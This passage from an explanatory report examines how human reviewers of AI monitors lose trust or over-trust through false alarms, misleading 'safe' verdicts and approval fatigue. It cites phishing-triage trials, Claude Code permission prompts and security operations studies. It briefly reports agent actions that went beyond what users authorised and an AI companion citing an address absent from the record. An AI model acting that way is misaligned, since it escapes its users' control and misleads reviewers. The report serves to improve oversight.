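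Matching is wasteful if people can't tell which alarms are true. A reviewer at the shop who matched a precision of 27% would read 18 of the day's 67 alarms, more or less at random, and find about 5 of the 18 bad promises the monitor had flagged. Skipping the other 49 alarms would save £98 in wages but cost about £530 in refunds. Although the monitor would still flag 90% of bad promises, it and the reviewer together would stop only 24%.

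In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), participants tracked a target on a screen and earned bonuses for tracking accurately and for responding quickly to warnings. They responded quickly when the warnings' precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate precision, response times split into a fast group and a slow group. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, report that most responses in this experiment were fast at a precision of 39% or more and slow at 25%.

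Getty and colleagues found these strategies essentially optimal given the study's bonuses and penalties. A slow response can therefore be the best choice for someone whose other work also counts. If the shop pays reviewers by the number of replies they close, skimming the alarms may be best for the reviewers but bad for the shop.

#### False alarms compared with misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms or misses do more harm. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge went out of its safe range, and the students had to press a key. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One alarm's 32 errors were all false alarms, and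 the other's were all misses. The researchers told students in advance which kind of error to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 32 false alarms | 32 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response time after a correct alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

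Students whose alarm sometimes went off falsely did worse on the gauge than students with no alarm. Students whose alarm sometimes missed events responded to a correct alarm about as fast as those with a perfect one, so misses did not reduce compliance.

False alarms also reduced reliance, which Meyer's distinction would not predict. This alarm never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was silent. But their tracking was worse than that of students with a perfect alarm, even in trials with no alarm and no failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lower trust in the whole system because they are obvious at once, while a miss may go unnoticed. The number of interruptions could also explain the result, since this group heard 72 alarms and the group with misses heard 8.

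An earlier eye-tracking experiment on simulated drone flights, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, had similar results. Frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes towards the instruments behind the alarm and away from their other tasks, although the experiment's statistical power was low. The wider evidence is mixed. Manzey and colleagues cite four studies that support treating compliance and reliance as independent and three that challenge it. One of the three is *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, which Meyer, who introduced the distinction, wrote with Wiczorek and Günzler.

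Dixon's experiment shows that the cost rule, which counts only the minutes spent reading each false alarm, leaves out some of the damage. It doesn't show that the shop should tolerate more misses. The students could watch the gauge themselves, and they found 95% of the failures that the alarm had missed. Nobody at the shop reads the unflagged replies, apart from a small sample, so nearly every miss costs £40.

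#### When people can check the alarm

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 people and alarms that were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. In the first, participants couldn't check whether an alarm was true, and most ignored many of the alarms when half or fewer were true. In the second, participants could check the data behind an alarm, though this took time away from another task, and this cry-wolf effect was much smaller.

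The improvement persisted when checking took more effort, but it depended on how much other work the participants had. This fits Dixon's results. People who can check an alarm may no longer ignore it, but checking takes attention, and their other work suffers. An AI monitor's reviewers can nearly always check, because the reply and the policy are available to read, so the shop should worry more about hurried checking than about alarms that nobody opens.

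### Air traffic control

Laboratory results suggest that false alarms would cause trouble in air traffic control, where software warns of aircraft that may come too close together. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these conflict alerts were nuisances in the centres that handle aircraft between airports. For low-altitude warnings, the figure was 91%.

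*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar records to examine 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or respond to them later, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

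That last finding probably explains much of the difference from the laboratory. A controller is already watching the aircraft and can check the alert against what they know, whereas the students in Dixon's experiment had a competing task and a gauge that was hard to read. Controllers are also trained and know that ignoring a true alert could kill people, while the students risked only part of a bonus. A false conflict alert often concerns two aircraft that are near each other, so the controller can see why it sounded.

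The study is weaker evidence than 497 alerts might suggest, because it compares only five facilities, which may differ in traffic and staffing as well as in false alerts. The radar record also shows only whether an aircraft changed course, not how much attention a controller gave an alert before deciding to do nothing. Conditions also vary between systems. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), which covers 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace, warns that frequent false alerts could lead controllers to disregard other alarms that use the same sound.

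The shop's reviewer is in a worse position to judge an alarm than an air traffic controller. The reviewer hasn't followed the conversation before the alarm, may not be able to tell which replies are dangerous, and seldom finds out what happened afterwards. The absence of a cry-wolf effect among controllers is therefore weak evidence that the shop's reviewer won't develop one. It does suggest that reviewers who know the agent's ordinary work well may cope better with false alarms than those who see only what the monitor sends.

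### Alarms that are correct but harmless

Security analysts have long dealt with something close to cosmetic change. In 2022 Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed and interviewed analysts for *99% False Positives*. The analysts attributed most of their so-called false positives to what the researchers call *benign triggers*, where the software correctly detected the activity it was designed to detect, but the activity was legitimate in that organisation.

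*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes tickets from a security centre where an AI companion drafts verdicts for analysts. The companion and the analyst disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the companion had called the activity malicious while the analyst closed the ticket as benign. One alert was for a computer that had contacted a public service for looking up internet addresses. Password-stealing malware uses such services to report where its victim is, but the service itself is benign. Analysts also closed tickets because the security system had already dropped the suspicious traffic.

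As with the brief heart-rhythm episodes in hospitals, a more accurate detector would not have prevented those alerts, because the computer really had contacted the service. The shop's reviewers should have two ways to close a harmless alarm, one for "the monitor misread this" and another for "this changed, but it doesn't matter". Many closures for the first reason call for a better score, while many for the second call for a different question or an updated baseline.

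These alarms may also do less damage to trust. In a driving-simulator experiment that Lees and Lee reported in 2007, collision warnings that seemed random reduced drivers' trust and compliance, while unnecessary warnings that drivers could connect to something on the road increased both. This is a reason to show the cause of every alarm, although drivers received far fewer warnings than a security analyst does, and the benefit may not hold at hundreds of alarms a day.

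Security practitioners still complain about false positives when they use AI. *The best defense against AI attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports on a 2026 survey of 536 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of those surveyed, 63% reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, with false positives among the main failures.

### Over-trust in "safe" verdicts

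Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) point out in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that apparent over-reliance is a recognised source of bad outcomes in many uses of computerised decision support. The clearest recent measurement comes from Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 security analysts judged emails that employees had reported as suspicious. A control group of 52 worked alone, 56 others saw the verdict and reasoning of Microsoft's AI agent, and a third group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had ordered them.

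The agent had made no mistakes on the original 93 emails, so Bono planted two in each analyst's queue of 25. The agent appeared to call one attack safe and one harmless email malicious, with plausible reasons for both. Bono also told the analysts that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Control group |
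|---|---|---|
| Attack called safe: analyst missed it | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless email called safe: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless email called malicious: analyst was wrong too | 54% | 48% |
| Attack called malicious: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "safe" verdict missed 2.7 times as many attacks as the control group. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept "malicious" verdicts without checking them. However, with about 50 people in each group, the trial may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

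The second row shows that the "safe" verdicts also did some good. Suppose the agent calls 100 emails safe and 5 of them are attacks, in line with what Bono told the analysts. At the measured rates, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Who reads the 100 emails | Attacks missed | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the verdict | 0.9 | 33 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 2.3 | 13 |
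| Nobody | 5 | 0 |

Showing the verdict prevents 20 false alarms and lets through about 1.5 more attacks, so it is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Bono recommends closing these emails unread (the last row), arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent anyway. But analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught more than half of the attacks, and closing the emails unread would miss all of those. The case for closing them is strong if the agent's "safe" verdicts are almost always right, but weak if 5% are wrong. Microsoft also has a commercial interest in the answer.

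The gap between 46% and 17% is a good reason for the shop to hide the monitor's verdict on the replies it samples to check for misses.

### Approving an agent's requests

Software agents often ask users for permission before running a command. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

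A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because perfect reviewers would approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. To test whether users were careless, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

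Testers blocked about 17% of the planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue probably explains the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached their fiftieth request may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment and may have assumed that nothing was at stake. Anthropic used the study to support making the automated check the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

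Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of the individual requests. A plan is easier to disagree with, since a user may want something else, but the difference suggests that people still exercise judgement when a question is infrequent and concerns something they care about. The shop could therefore ask a manager to approve a new refund rule once, instead of asking a reviewer to approve every refund under it.

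In Anthropic's earlier test, the automated check also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so people would see far fewer interruptions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Graded alarms

A *likelihood alarm* shows the reviewer how likely a case is to be real, for example by labelling it "possible" or "likely". In early laboratory tests, these alarms helped people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that three-level systems can reduce the problems of binary alarms and make decisions more accurate.

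The shop's two thresholds show why. Of its 67 alarms, 22 also pass the stricter threshold. These "likely" alarms include 12 bad promises, a precision of 55%. The other 45, the "possible" alarms, include 6, or 13%. A reviewer who matches probabilities would read about 12 "likely" alarms and 6 "possible" ones. The total is still 18 readings, but the reviewer would find about 7 bad promises instead of 5. A reviewer who read 18 "likely" alarms and no "possible" ones would find about 10.

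Reviewers may learn to ignore "possible" alarms altogether. At 13%, these alarms are still well above the 5% likelihood at which the shop should read a reply, so the label should include what to do as well as how likely the case is. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies examine how such signals affect security analysts' decisions, particularly where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

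### Showing the change and the reason

Manzey's experiments are good evidence for giving people the data behind an alarm. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey) treats both this and graded alarms as countermeasures to the cry-wolf effect. For the shop, reviewers would see the old and new sentences side by side with the changed words marked, next to the refund policy rule that the new sentence seems to break.

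An explanation written by a model may not protect reviewers from a wrong verdict. In Bono's trial, the wrong verdicts came with reasons borrowed from similar emails, and analysts missed far more attacks than they did without the agent. The reasons did not prevent these misses, though they may not have caused them, since Bono did not test the verdicts and reasons separately. The companion in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* once named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any tool's results. An analyst caught the error, but a program could also have caught it by checking that everything the explanation quoted was in the record.

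The explanation should also help the reviewer disagree with the monitor. A monitor could show the most suspicious sentence along with the best evidence that the reply is harmless, such as a manager's approval. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls for interfaces that strengthen analysts' judgement instead of bypassing it. Reviewers can dispute a change more easily when it is described in plain questions, as in the hospital scribe case, than when they see only a score.

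### Feedback on outcomes

Reviewers can adjust their trust only if they learn how good the monitor is. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, participants improved with practice and partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but they kept responding to warnings that carried no information. They found these warnings especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display being judged.

Experience alone is therefore not enough, and a reviewer's experience is lopsided. Each false alarm takes five minutes of the reviewer's time, while a miss may surface weeks later in another department's accounts. At 27% precision, a run of ten false alarms happens by chance about once every 85 alarms, or a little less than once a day for someone who reads 67 alarms a day, but a reviewer who has just closed ten in a row might conclude that the monitor is useless. The shop could send reviewers a short weekly summary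 with the number of real alarms, the payments stopped and the misses found by sampling.

Honest feedback will sometimes lower trust. If the monitor has become worse, it should.

### Planted test cases

Microsoft and Anthropic both planted errors to test reviewers, and a working team can do the same. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. The shop could add one planted alarm a day to the ordinary queue, using an edited copy of a real reply with no customer or payment involved.

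The planted alarms should include harmless changes, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects every reply would get a perfect score. The paired edits for testing the monitor can also be used here. Some planted cases should also go among the sampled replies that raised no alarm, because Bono found people were most easily misled there.

Planting one case a day measures reviewers' catch rate slowly. If reviewers catch 27 of 30 planted bad promises, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 73% to 98%. For a drop from 90% to 60%, Lorden's formula gives a detection delay of about 15 planted cases, or three working weeks, if the shop accepts one false alarm per 100 such cases. Planting more cases would shorten the wait but take reviewers' time away from real alarms.

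Planting cases may also keep reviewers alert, but this is less certain. It makes real-looking cases more common, so reviewers who match their effort to the alarms' precision should try harder. Neither Microsoft's nor Anthropic's study tested this, however, and reviewers who feel their employer is trying to catch them out may resent the monitor. The shop should tell reviewers that planted cases exist and use the results to improve the alarms, not to rank staff.

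### Signs of lost trust

*Response times* can rise or fall when a reviewer doubts the monitor. The reviewer may leave alarms unopened for longer, as Getty's participants did, or open them promptly and close them after a glance. The shop should therefore record the wait and the reading time separately, and look at the distribution of each as well as the average. If reviewers open half the alarms at once and the other half after two hours, the average wait is one hour, even though no alarm waited close to an hour.

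Dismissal rates are hard to interpret without an independent estimate of precision. At a precision of 27%, careful reviewers should dismiss the 73% of alarms that are false. Suppose the dismissal rate rises to 90%, but a second person who reads a random sample of alarms still finds that 27% are real. Reviewers are acting on 10 of every 100 alarms although 27 are real, so they are dismissing at least 17 real cases.

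*Agreement between reviewers* can mislead as well. Two people who each dismiss 95% of alarms at random will agree on 90.5% of them. The shop should use a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, such as Cohen's kappa, which would be about zero here. Agreement with the monitor can also mislead, because Bono's analysts agreed more often with the agent's "safe" verdicts whether those verdicts were right or wrong. Giving reviewers a few cases without the monitor's verdict would show how much the verdict sways them.

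People who have lost patience may also turn off the permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. At the shop, the equivalents would be a growing list of shelved alarms or an email filter that files alerts unread.

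When any of these signs appears, the team should measure the monitor's precision again before retraining reviewers. If precision has fallen from 27% to 5% because an updated model judge now reacts to greetings, the reviewers have noticed a fault in the monitor, and the team should repair it.
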